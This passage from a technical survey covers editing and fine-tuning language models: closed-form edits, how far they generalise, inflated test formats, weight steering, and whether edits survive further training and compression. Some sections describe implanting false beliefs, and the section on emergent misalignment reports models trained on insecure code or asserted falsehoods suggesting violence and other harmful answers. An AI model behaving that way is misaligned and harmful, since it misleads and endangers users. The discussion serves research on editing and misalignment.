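An edit may also fail because the network stores the relevant concept in a form that is hard to isolate. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, use gradient descent to make image classifiers easier to edit later. They found that language models mostly edited the last layer, where they shifted weight from one class to another along a direction d that distinguishes the images to be changed. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, simulates edits of this kind:

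W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

W₀ is the last layer's matrix before the shift. The vectors e_t and e_y select the rows for the new and old classes, so the edit adds βd to the new class's row and subtracts it from the old class's row. Suppose the old class leads by 3 points on the images to be changed, and these images have an average component of 2 along d. With β = 1, the new class gains 2 points on average and the old class loses 2, which puts the new class ahead by 1. An image with no component along d keeps its scores.

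At each training step, the method applies a temporary edit and checks whether unseen images of the same concept move to the new class and whether other images keep their predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the original weights to reduce errors on both checks along with the usual classification error, and the method then discards the edit. The network learns features that let a simple formula make such edits, including for concepts that did not appear in the temporary edits.

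The researchers scored later edits by the share of target images corrected minus the share of other images disturbed. Across nine settings, preparation raised GPT-6 Astra's average from 0.63 to 0.74 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.60 to 0.72. The benefit was largest where standard networks were hard to edit. Opus's score for relabelling bird species in a vision transformer rose from 0.33 to 0.76, while preparation added little on average in four easier settings. An older method that practises gradient updates instead of closed-form edits averaged 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus, which was not significantly different statistically.

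How easily a network can be edited therefore depends partly on its earlier training. The edits still lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points. They only moved images between existing classes, so this training made it easier to redirect what a classifier could already recognise. No one has tested whether similar training would help an editor add a multi-step procedure to a language model.

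## Whether the change generalises

The LoRA adapters that answered nearly every familiar spatial question did much worse on new combinations of heading and answer. Closed-form edits carry the same risk, because success on the inputs used to make a change is weak evidence about other inputs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a Llama model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their example can illustrate four tests of generalisation:

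- Rewording: the model gets the same question in different words, such as what oven setting a sponge needs.
- Consequences: the answer depends on the fact, but the question doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries.
- Free-form answers: the model writes as much as it likes, for example a whole recipe, and decides when to stop.
- Unfamiliar situations: the task looks nothing like the source examples, such as writing the control program for a smart oven.

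A change can pass the first test and fail the other three. Suppose an edited model completes "The best temperature for baking a cake is" with 450°F, and does the same when someone rephrases the sentence. The model might write a recipe that begins with 450°F and switches to 350°F halfway through, and it might use 350°F throughout when it writes an oven program or gives safety advice.

The two-dimensional ROME example shows how one edit can generalise both too little and too much. With C equal to the identity, the edit for the key (1, 0) adds the input's first number to the second output. A reworded question with the key (0.9, 0.1) gets 90% of the intended change. A question about bakery safety with the key (0, 1) gets none of it, so the model answers as before even though this answer should also change. An unrelated question with the key (1, 1) gets the full change, although its answer should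 stay the same.

Logic determines which answers should change when a fact is changed, but the operator has to decide which should change when a tendency is. An operator who wants brief answers may or may not want brief essays, so shorter essays could count as a success or as a side effect.

### How the test format inflates success

Most editing papers report near-perfect success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether edited models could answer ordinary questions they had got wrong before the edit. Across three models and six editing methods, the average success rate was 95.6% in the usual test format and 38.9% in a realistic one.

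The usual test format helps the model in four ways. It repeats the exact prompt used for the edit. It also uses teacher forcing, which means the model is given the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each token of the answer, even if it would have written something else. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first name wrong, it is still given "Wilhelm" before predicting "Conrad". The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for matching tokens.

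The researchers removed these aids from tests of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is the baseline that fine-tunes a single location in the model.

| Test format | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add a task instruction to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model build on its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
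| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step reduced accuracy the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly dated April Fools' Day to 1 April, then wrote that it ended on 2 April. This is probably because these methods optimise the answer but not what comes after it. The task instruction reduced the problem. Without it, when the model chose where to stop, only 20.2% of FT-M's answers were correct, compared with 47.8% of ROME's and 46.1% of MEMIT's.

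Neither family handled rewording consistently better. Under realistic conditions, rewording hurt ROME more than FT-M on these questions. ROME fell from 58.5% to 41.1% in Llama 2, from 55.5% to 43.5% in Mistral and from 69.1% to 57.0% in Llama 3. FT-M lost about five points in Llama 2 and six in Mistral, and gained slightly in Llama 3. On CounterFact, ROME did better in Mistral, where it gave the new answer to 48.8% of paraphrases and FT-M to 22.0%. FT-M did better in Llama 3, with 61.3% against ROME's 49.1%.

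These figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly in the realistic format, compared with 22.9% to 53.1% for models edited with FT-M.

### Using a fact without being asked for it

Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on the harder tests. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The facts ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity, and each came with a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

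For fine-tuning, a language model turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA on the mix. AlphaEdit can't learn from documents, so they split each description into one-sentence claims and rewrote each claim as a subject with an old and a new object.

The fine-tuned models used the implanted facts in programming tasks, in questions about consequences and in rough numerical estimates, except for some of the most implausible facts. The AlphaEdit models mostly failed these tests, often because they had learned only part of the implanted fact. Models given the false fact in a system prompt did well on the same tests, but the effect largely disappeared when a second language model argued against the fact. Most facts implanted by fine-tuning persisted through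 four turns of such debate, and also after a warning that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false.

Changes made by fine-tuning did not always generalise either. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

On direct questions, training on 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents, but on questions about consequences it worked much worse. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't produce wide generalisation, and the variety of the documents matters a great deal. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim brought no consistent gain. Slocum and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to AlphaEdit's format. Claims need enough context to make sense by themselves, but with long phrases the edit partly attaches the new object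 to the surrounding words instead of the subject.

AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT also leave much of the old knowledge in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reversed ROME and MEMIT edits by removing selected weights from the edited layer, so the old answers were still recoverable. If the connections to those answers also survive, a question about the consequences of an edited fact can lead the model to the old answer without triggering the edit.

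An edit is more likely to affect the answer when the question names the edited subject. Suppose an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris, and a user asks which currency people use in the country where it stands. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited chat models two-step questions like this as ordinary user messages. A language model scored how well the answers agreed with the new fact, from 0 to 100.

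| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The ROME-edited Qwen model worked step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers. In the Space Needle example, it would first write that the tower is in Paris and then give the French currency. The edit has to change only the first step, because the model could already do the second. Earlier tests required the model to complete a sentence directly with the final answer, which left no room for this reasoning.

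These results are consistent with AlphaEdit's failures on the cake questions. "Space Needle" appears in the question and produces the key that triggers the edit, but a question about bakery safety may never produce the key for baking temperature. The fine-tuning baseline trained on the edit itself, while Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents, so the two studies don't disagree about which family of methods generalises better.

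### New answers in the wrong places

Edited models also give the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about other attributes of the edited subject, comparable to asking who designed the Space Needle. The models assigned a higher probability to the new object ("Paris") than to the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with about 2% for the unedited Llama and Mistral models. When the questions asked about the same attribute of a different subject, the rate was 18% to 21%, not far above the 10% and 16% for the two unedited models.

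An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris satisfies MEMIT's objective equally well whether the model learns the new location or just learns to produce "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. The simple association with "Paris" is easy to store because the key comes from the subject, here the Space Needle.

Part of the overfitting came from the learning rate used in the gradient descent search for the target output, not from the formula that writes the weights. MEMIT and many of its successors use a rate of 0.5, taken from ROME. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces targets of abnormal length, and that a later step which limits their length still leaves them outside the normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 produced targets of normal length. This change alone reduced overfitting more than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with three added sets of constraints designed to reduce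 it.

The change spread even further with plain fine-tuning on the edit. In Llama, the model preferred the new object in 88% of questions about other attributes of the same subject and in 92% of questions about other subjects. Fine-tuning on varied documents caused a milder form of the problem. Slocum and colleagues found that their models sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in loosely related conversations. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for a nerve disease, mentioned the drug in a general answer about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, which trained the model to bring up the topic mainly after that tag.

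### Contrastive weight steering

Tendencies need their own tests, because a model that flatters users in multiple-choice questions may not do so in conversation. The main evidence on how far such changes reach concerns contrastive weight steering, which *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* introduced. The method makes two small fine-tuned models, one trained towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracts one set of weights from the other:

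w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ_new = θ₀ + αw

Here θ₀ is the original weights and α is the strength, which is negative when the operator wants less of the behaviour. The researchers generate the training answers with the model itself, using a system prompt to instruct it to show the behaviour or its opposite. They remove that prompt before training.

The subtraction cancels the weight changes that the two training runs share. Suppose training on sycophantic answers changes two weights by (3, 2), and training on candid answers changes them by (−1, 2). The shared 2 might reflect the length or layout of the answers. Subtracting leaves (4, 0), whereas an ordinary task vector from the sycophantic model would keep the 2. Features that differ by accident between the two sets of answers do not cancel, and steering vectors have the same weakness.

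According to the paper, weight steering often generalises further than activation steering and controls behaviour more strongly before general abilities decline. Activation steering had a surprisingly weak effect on sycophancy questions that were less like the training examples than those in earlier steering research. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the answer's claims and not just its tone. In another test, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then gave it problems in which the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering was again better at countering the habit of following the user.

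For the evil trait, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned first, activation steering also made its final choice more likely to conflict with its reasoning. For refusals, the researchers tested harmful requests disguised as school mathematics problems. Weight steering worked on these, while activation steering based on the same examples did not. Ordinary training that included some refusals also generalised surprisingly far, so the gain over activation steering here did not depend on subtracting models.

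One plausible reason for the difference is that a steering vector adds the same vector to the activations at a chosen layer for every input, while a trained weight difference changes the way many layers respond to each input. The researchers describe their tasks as simple and controlled. They compared weight steering with only one activation-steering method, and they measured side effects with narrow multiple-choice tests.

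Contrastive weight steering gets its weight difference from training, so its results don't carry over to closed-form edits, for which there is less evidence. Training-Free Task Vectors changed Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA only slightly. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used model editing to move a model towards an expert's way of judging. The edits produced small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own.

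### Faults that an edit inherits from its direction

A scaling edit reproduces the effect of scaling along a direction d at run time. If d represents the behaviour badly, the edit stores that fault in the checkpoint and applies it to every input.

Steering vectors are often unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) notes from earlier work that a vector that works on average may do nothing for some inputs or push them the wrong way, and that vectors transfer poorly when the prompts change. Braun looked for the causes in 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. Agreement between the paired differences and clear separation of the positive and negative examples along the vector's direction both predicted reliable steering.

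Suppose two pairs of examples have the differences (4, 1) and (−2, 1). Their mean is (1, 1). The cosine between the mean and the first difference is 0.86, so adding the mean moves the first input roughly as intended. The cosine with the second difference is −0.32, so the same vector moves the second input partly away from the behaviour. No positive strength fixes this, because a larger multiple pushes the second input further in the wrong direction.

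Braun concludes that vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, more examples would make the estimate of that direction more precise, but the direction would still fit poorly. Changing the wording of the training prompts did not help much either. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

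*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction in either model that could be used to steer capitulation, which means giving in when a user objects to an answer. A closed-form formula would still turn the average difference in activations into a weight edit. The paper also cites Genadi and colleagues, who could read sycophancy from several kinds of activation but could steer it only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Being able to read a behaviour from a direction therefore doesn't show that editing along it will work.

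An edit may avoid some weaknesses of run-time steering because its row determines which inputs it acts on. But changing the row can't correct an output direction that is wrong for those inputs.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can also generalise far beyond what anyone intended. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Under Domingues and colleagues' definition, fine-tuning must cause an increase in misaligned behaviour, both the prompts and the content of the answers must fall outside the training domain, and loss of ability must not explain the increase.

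The effect depends on what the examples imply, and it largely disappears when the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that natural, human-written data caused the effect only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In the same paper, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

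Training on harmless falsehoods can also cause misalignment on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. With the mathematics data, 4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on mildly wrong solutions, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. General ability hardly changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had found a slightly stronger effect from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice, so the way misalignment varies with the degree of error may differ between harmful advice and harmless errors.

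Their next experiment resembles model editing, because each training set changed a single fact. The researchers used instructions to generate the answers, then trained on the answers alone. In one version, they told the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In another, they described a world in which the false fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that version, misalignment rose with the model's remaining belief in the true fact, as measured by a probe (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). The researchers suggest that the conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true causes the misalignment, though a correlation across 12 facts can't establish this.

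Researchers disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow change and has a lower loss. In line with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They also found that misalignment varied considerably between questions. Domingues and colleagues add that reported misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in very different ways.

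There appears to be no published test of whether closed-form edits cause emergent misalignment, but some findings suggest that they could. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the activations of a model with no harmful training raised it to as much as 45.4%. If adding these directions to the activations can cause misalignment, a closed-form edit that writes them into the weights may do so too. An edit made for a legitimate purpose would risk the same effect if its direction overlapped with these directions.

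A different concern with editing facts is that it might cause misalignment. AlphaEdit can make a model state a new fact while most of its related knowledge stays the same. In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the most misaligned fine-tuned models were in a similar state. However, those models learnt from many examples to assert what they represented as false, and changing one stored association may not teach a model anything so general. This could be tested by using closed-form editing to insert the same 12 facts into models, then asking them the same unrelated questions.

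### Whether changing less means generalising less

One might expect a local edit to generalise less than fine-tuning because it changes less of the model. This argument assumes that closed-form edits make smaller changes, that smaller weight changes affect behaviour less, and that smaller effects reach fewer kinds of input. The experiments in which fine-tuning generalised further also support it.

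A closed-form edit can be a larger change than fine-tuning. A scaling edit can alter every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the handwritten rule for counting letters changed nearly all of a model's 7 billion weights. A rank-one LoRA on a single layer can be a smaller change than either.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. An edit that adds 0.1 times an input entry that is always close to 10 changes every output by about 1. Another edit that adds 5 times an entry that is nearly always zero is fifty times larger, but it almost never changes the output. The effect depends on how strongly typical inputs activate the row and how later layers respond to the column. Domingues and colleagues note that even a single rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment.

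A model's behaviour can change broadly with only a small change to its weights, or with none. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed harmful answers in the prompt and left the weights untouched. Broad misalignment was 30.0 points higher for financial advice and 31.6 points higher for sports advice when the prompt presented the answers as examples of the model's own conduct than when it presented the same answers as evidence about someone else. MEMIT changes only a few matrices, but the new answer then appears in the model's responses to most questions about the edited subject.

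The experiments that favour fine-tuning compare methods that differ in more than the size of the change. In *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuning used 40,000 varied documents, while AlphaEdit used a list of single-sentence claims. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the LoRA from rank 64 to rank 1, one pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored strong results. A small weight difference could therefore store a fact that generalised, if the training data covered enough situations and training lasted long enough.

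A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. An edit tied to one key acts only on inputs that produce a similar key, and a question about a distant consequence may not produce one. Fine-tuning on varied documents can link the fact to many different inputs. A fair comparison would fit a closed-form edit to activations from the same documents, or limit fine-tuning to the claims that AlphaEdit received. The paraphrase experiment comes close to the second option, and fine-tuning also did much worse on consequences there.

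## Whether the change persists when the checkpoint is changed again

After an operator edits or fine-tunes a checkpoint, someone else often changes it again. A customer may train it on support conversations, or an engineer may compress it to fit a smaller machine. This later change may erase the first change from the weights, or leave it there while the model behaves much as it did before the first change. In the main experiment on a behaviour edit, one model went back to long answers while almost all of the edit stayed in its weights, so persistence should be measured separately in behaviour and in weights.

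### Measuring behaviour and weights separately

Glass and colleagues measure how much of a brevity edit's effect survives later training with a preservation score. If L is the average length of an answer in tokens, the score is

P = (L_original − L_trained) / (L_original − L_edited)

P is the reduction in answer length after training divided by the reduction right after the edit, both measured from the original length. If an edit cuts answers from 100 tokens to 60 and training then lengthens them to 70, P is 30/40, or 0.75. A P of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means answers have returned to their original length. P is negative if answers become longer than they were originally, and above 1 if training shortens them further.

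For the weights, let E be the weight difference that the edit made and U the weight difference that later training made. The share of the edit that training reversed is

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If U = −E, the share is 1. If an edit added (2, 0) to two weights and training then added (−0.5, 3), the sum of products is −1, ‖E‖² is 4, and training reversed a quarter of the edit. The large change to the other weight doesn't count, because the edit never touched that weight.

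Glass and colleagues also report a vector recovery ratio, ρ, which compares the length of the row dᵀW before the edit, after the edit and after training. This length measures how strongly the matrix W writes along the behaviour direction d. The ratio is 0 if the length after training is still what it was after the edit, and 1 if it has returned to its original value.

### A brevity edit after further training

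The researchers used the scaling formula to edit five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each model, an automated search tried 200 combinations of direction and layer strengths. From the combinations that shortened answers by more than 35%, they kept the one that least changed the model's predictions on other prompts.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model with either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning took 1,024 steps on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with written answers. RLHF took about 420 steps, with prompts from an Anthropic dataset. They did not choose either dataset to oppose brevity. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens when the prompt asked for a very brief summary, with P in brackets.

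| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 (1.00) | 54.6 (0.95) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 (1.18) | 77.4 (1.09) |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 (1.22) | 75.1 (1.02) |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 (0.29) | 15.3 (1.13) |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 (−0.03) | 74.5 (0.96) |

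P averages 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while Qwen and SOLAR lost most or all of it. Qwen's score is low partly because its answers were already brief, and training lengthened them by only about ten tokens.

In SOLAR, the edit removed 54.4 tokens, and after supervised fine-tuning the answers were 1.7 tokens longer than the original ones:

P = (126.5 − 128.2) / (126.5 − 72.1) = −1.7 / 54.4 = −0.03

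The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.10, so the result is compatible with a complete return to the original length. Yet the weights hardly moved back: vector recovery was at most 0.001 in every brevity run, including SOLAR's, and supervised fine-tuning reversed 0.04% of the brevity edits on average. When the study tested edits to how readily models refuse requests, supervised fine-tuning again restored much of the original behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact.

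Glass and colleagues argue that a behaviour erodes to the extent that later training opposes it. Their results fit this idea loosely, but they did not vary the amount of opposing data. The same OpenOrca examples lengthened SOLAR's answers by 56 tokens and shortened those of two Llama models, so the outcome must also depend on the model. RLHF preserved brevity in all five models, but it used different data and a learning rate ten times lower for the model's weights, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is less damaging to edits in general.

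The supervised results also lack a control, because nobody gave the unedited models the same fine-tuning and then measured their answers. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the edit still affected SOLAR's answer length of 128.2 tokens. If the unedited SOLAR would also have ended up at about 128 tokens after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, the edit had stopped working. If its answers would have grown to, say, 180 tokens, the edit was still shortening them by about 52 tokens.

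The RLHF experiments did include this control. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, while the edited models' answers went from 60.7 to 59.4. The gap between unedited and edited models shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, about 77% of its former size. In Llama 3.1 it shrank from 84.7 tokens to 53.9. P averages 1.03, which suggests no loss, but it compares a trained model with an untrained one, so it includes any shortening that the training would have produced without the edit.

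### How answers can lengthen while the edit stays

The edit has the form E = a d(dᵀW), so the only part of a training update U that can reverse it is the row dᵀU, which holds the changes to what the matrix writes along d. Putting E into the formula for rev gives, for a single matrix,

rev = −(u/a) cos θ

Here u is the length of dᵀU divided by the length of dᵀW, and θ is the angle between those two rows. Training can undo much of an edit only if its update along d, dᵀU, is large and points against the old row, dᵀW. If the edit was a suppression, the update must instead point along the old row.

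Neither condition held. In the brevity runs, u averaged 1.35% after supervised fine-tuning, so even an update aimed exactly at reversal would undo only 2.7% of an edit of strength a = 0.5. The updates weren't aimed at reversal either. Glass and colleagues report the cosine for six runs, none of them on brevity, and its mean was 0.071, close to a right angle. They emphasise the angle more than the size, but the small size of the update would have kept the reversal small at any angle. Supervised fine-tuning still affected d more than a random direction. Relative to what was there before, it changed what the brevity-edited matrices write along d 1.65 times as much as what they write along a random direction.

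An update at a right angle to the old row can still cancel the edit's effect on most inputs. Suppose W is the identity, d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, so the edit changes the row dᵀW from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). Suppose also that most inputs are close to (1, 10). For the input (1, 10), the edit raises the output's component along d from 1 to 1.5. If training then changes the row by (0, −0.05), rev is zero because this change is at a right angle to (1, 0), but the component falls by 0.5, back to 1. The measure rev weights all input directions equally, whereas real inputs are concentrated in some of them, which is also why ROME needs the matrix C. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that rev detects only a linear reversal of the edit itself.

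Whether this happened in SOLAR is unknown. Training may instead have changed earlier layers so that less of the brevity signal reaches the edited matrices, made later layers stop responding to the component along d, or taught the model to lengthen its answers through a different direction. The researchers suspect that the models bypass the edit, perhaps through circuits they already had, but they measured only the attention output matrices and down-projections and did not trace the route.

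Two further measurements would help explain why answers became long again after supervised fine-tuning. The first is the size of the activations' component along d before and after fine-tuning. If the component is still enlarged when answers are long again, the later layers must have changed their response to it. The second is answer length when d is amplified again in the fine-tuned model. If answers became short again, d would still control length. Glass and colleagues expect that it would not, because training methods designed to resist steering have that effect.

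Finding the edit in the weights is no evidence that the behaviour has survived. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour after every round of training. They prefer run-time steering where the software allows it, since anyone can recompute the steering vector for the new model. An operator could also recompute a closed-form edit, but only after noticing that the old one had failed.

### The missing comparison with trained brevity

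As Glass and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment did not include a model trained to be brief, so it cannot show whether a closed-form edit is more or less durable than fine-tuning. The edited SOLAR model lost its brevity, but a SOLAR model that had learnt brevity from examples might have lost it just as completely.

A fair test would need three copies of each model. The first would receive the closed-form edit, the second would train on short answers until it was equally brief on the test prompts, and the third would stay unchanged. All three would then receive the same further training. The unchanged copy would show how the new data alone affects answer length, and any difference between the other two would be due to how they became brief. A model damaged by an edit may change more during later training because it has more to relearn, so the two brief copies should also start with similar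 general ability.

### Edited facts after fine-tuning

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares how well factual edits made by different methods persist. Wen and Zhang replaced 50 facts that a model knew with confidence, fine-tuned the model on unrelated data and checked whether the new answers remained. They also tracked 100 unedited facts for reference. They removed any text that shared content words with the facts from the training data, so the training never directly contradicted an edit.

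They edited the model with ROME, with fine-tuning of a single down-projection, and with MALMEN, which trains an auxiliary network as MEND does but combines the network's proposed changes by least squares. They continued each edit until the model gave the new answer, so every method started with a 100% success rate. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions.

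| Still correct after fine-tuning | ROME | Fine-tuning one matrix | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Unedited facts | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

The trained edit lasted longer here than the closed-form one, by roughly 13 facts out of 50. MALMEN did best. Its similar figures for edited and unedited facts are misleading because the losses came at different stages. The edited facts lost almost a fifth during fine-tuning, while the unedited ones had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during the edit and lost little afterwards.

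Which method keeps the most edited facts depends on the later training. Wen and Zhang tried four kinds on GPT-2 XL: web text, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, general instructions, and 3,000 short factual statements in the same format as the edits. ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edited facts after the first three, but ROME kept the most after the factual statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a new fact to the format of the sentence used for the edit, so training on the same format strengthens the link and training on other text weakens it. MEMIT, which changed ten facts at a time, kept fewer than ROME.

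The methods also changed different layers, which complicates the comparison. In Llama, the fine-tuning edit changed layer 1, ROME changed layer 6, and MALMEN changed the last six of the 32 layers. In GPT-2 XL, moving a ROME or fine-tuning edit from one early layer to another made little difference, but the choice of layers for later training mattered a lot. When Wen and Zhang trained a window of five layers, edited facts degraded most if the window was centred on the edited layer. When they trained only the layers above the 40th of 48, edited facts persisted as well as unedited ones.

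Freezing the edited layers can therefore protect a fact, although training then takes longer and the model has less capacity to learn. Freezing suits a brevity edit less well, because that edit can change matrices in many layers, and freezing them all would leave little to train. The SOLAR result also shows that the behaviour can return even when the edited weights barely change.

In one example, Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 0.992. Further training on web text lowered it to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the text and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. By then the most likely answer was "Intel" rather than the original answer, "Microsoft".

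Other ROME edits were lost in the same way, and a related but wrong answer usually replaced the new one. Checking only whether the old answer had returned would miss these losses. Unedited facts lasted better than the edits, even though their average probability started at about 60%, compared with above 99% for the new answers right after editing.

Wen and Zhang attribute the difference to how the model learnt each fact. Pretraining presents a fact in many different sentences, while an edit usually relies on one wording and changes a few layers. If they are right, fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, should produce more durable facts than either ROME or fine-tuning on a single statement. Wen and Zhang did not test that kind of training.

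### An edit made midway through training

An edit can also become redundant. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that match images with captions. It scores CLIP out of 600 by adding six percentages, which are how often the right match appears in the top one, five and ten results when searching for images and when searching for captions.

One experiment inserted a closed-form edit written by GPT-6 Astra at step 250 of a 500-step fine-tuning run. The edit immediately raised the score by 2.1 points. After the remaining 250 steps, the advantage was 0.45 points, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 1.12 over three repetitions, so the edit may have had no lasting benefit.

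Alomari and colleagues conclude that continued fine-tuning recovers much of the same gain without the edit. The unedited model may simply have caught up, without training having removed anything from the edited one. When they applied their own closed-form recipe to models without fine-tuning for similar tasks, it closed between 6.9% and 13% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For two models that had already had such fine-tuning, it closed only 2.5% and 3.9%. Fine-tuning had apparently already corrected some of the errors that the edit corrects, which supports the idea that the unedited model caught up.

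The benefit of an edit can depend heavily on the goal of later training. In *TowerBridge*, both the edit and the training aimed at better matching, so the edit lost its advantage while the model kept improving. An operator who already plans to fine-tune a model towards the same goal may gain little from editing it first. The experiment did not examine facts or tendencies in a language model.

### Compression

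Many operators compress a model before serving it. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined both with edits to facts in Llama 3 8B. They made ten batches of 50 edits with MEMIT, fine-tuning or LoRA, and compressed the model either before or after editing.

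They report the error in the better order and the difference between the two orders, from which one can calculate the share of edits that worked in each. The table gives the share for the better order first. The two pruning methods removed 25% of the weights, and the two quantisation methods reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4.

| Compression method | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
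| Wanda (pruning) | 99%, 96% | 95%, 87% | 95%, 71% |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 99%, 96% | 86%, 85% | 91%, 87% |
| AWQ (quantisation) | 99%, 95% | 100%, 92% | 93%, 92% |
| GPTQ (quantisation) | 79%, 43% | 58%, 21% | 84%, 81% |

Persistence matters when the edit comes before the compression. This order generally worked worse than the reverse for AWQ and pruning, but it worked better for GPTQ, so a checkpoint edited and then compressed with GPTQ should be near the higher figures in the last row. Neither family was consistently more durable. MEMIT's edits survived GPTQ best, while plain fine-tuning did best with the other three compression methods. With stronger compression, fine-tuning often beat both alternatives.

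Kolbeinsson and colleagues rank MEMIT first by counting how often each editor did best across all their measures, but they note that many of these wins were narrow. They also found that a general knowledge test can miss damage to the edits. With MEMIT and Wanda, the order of editing and pruning changed the success of the edits by 24 percentage points but barely affected MMLU accuracy.

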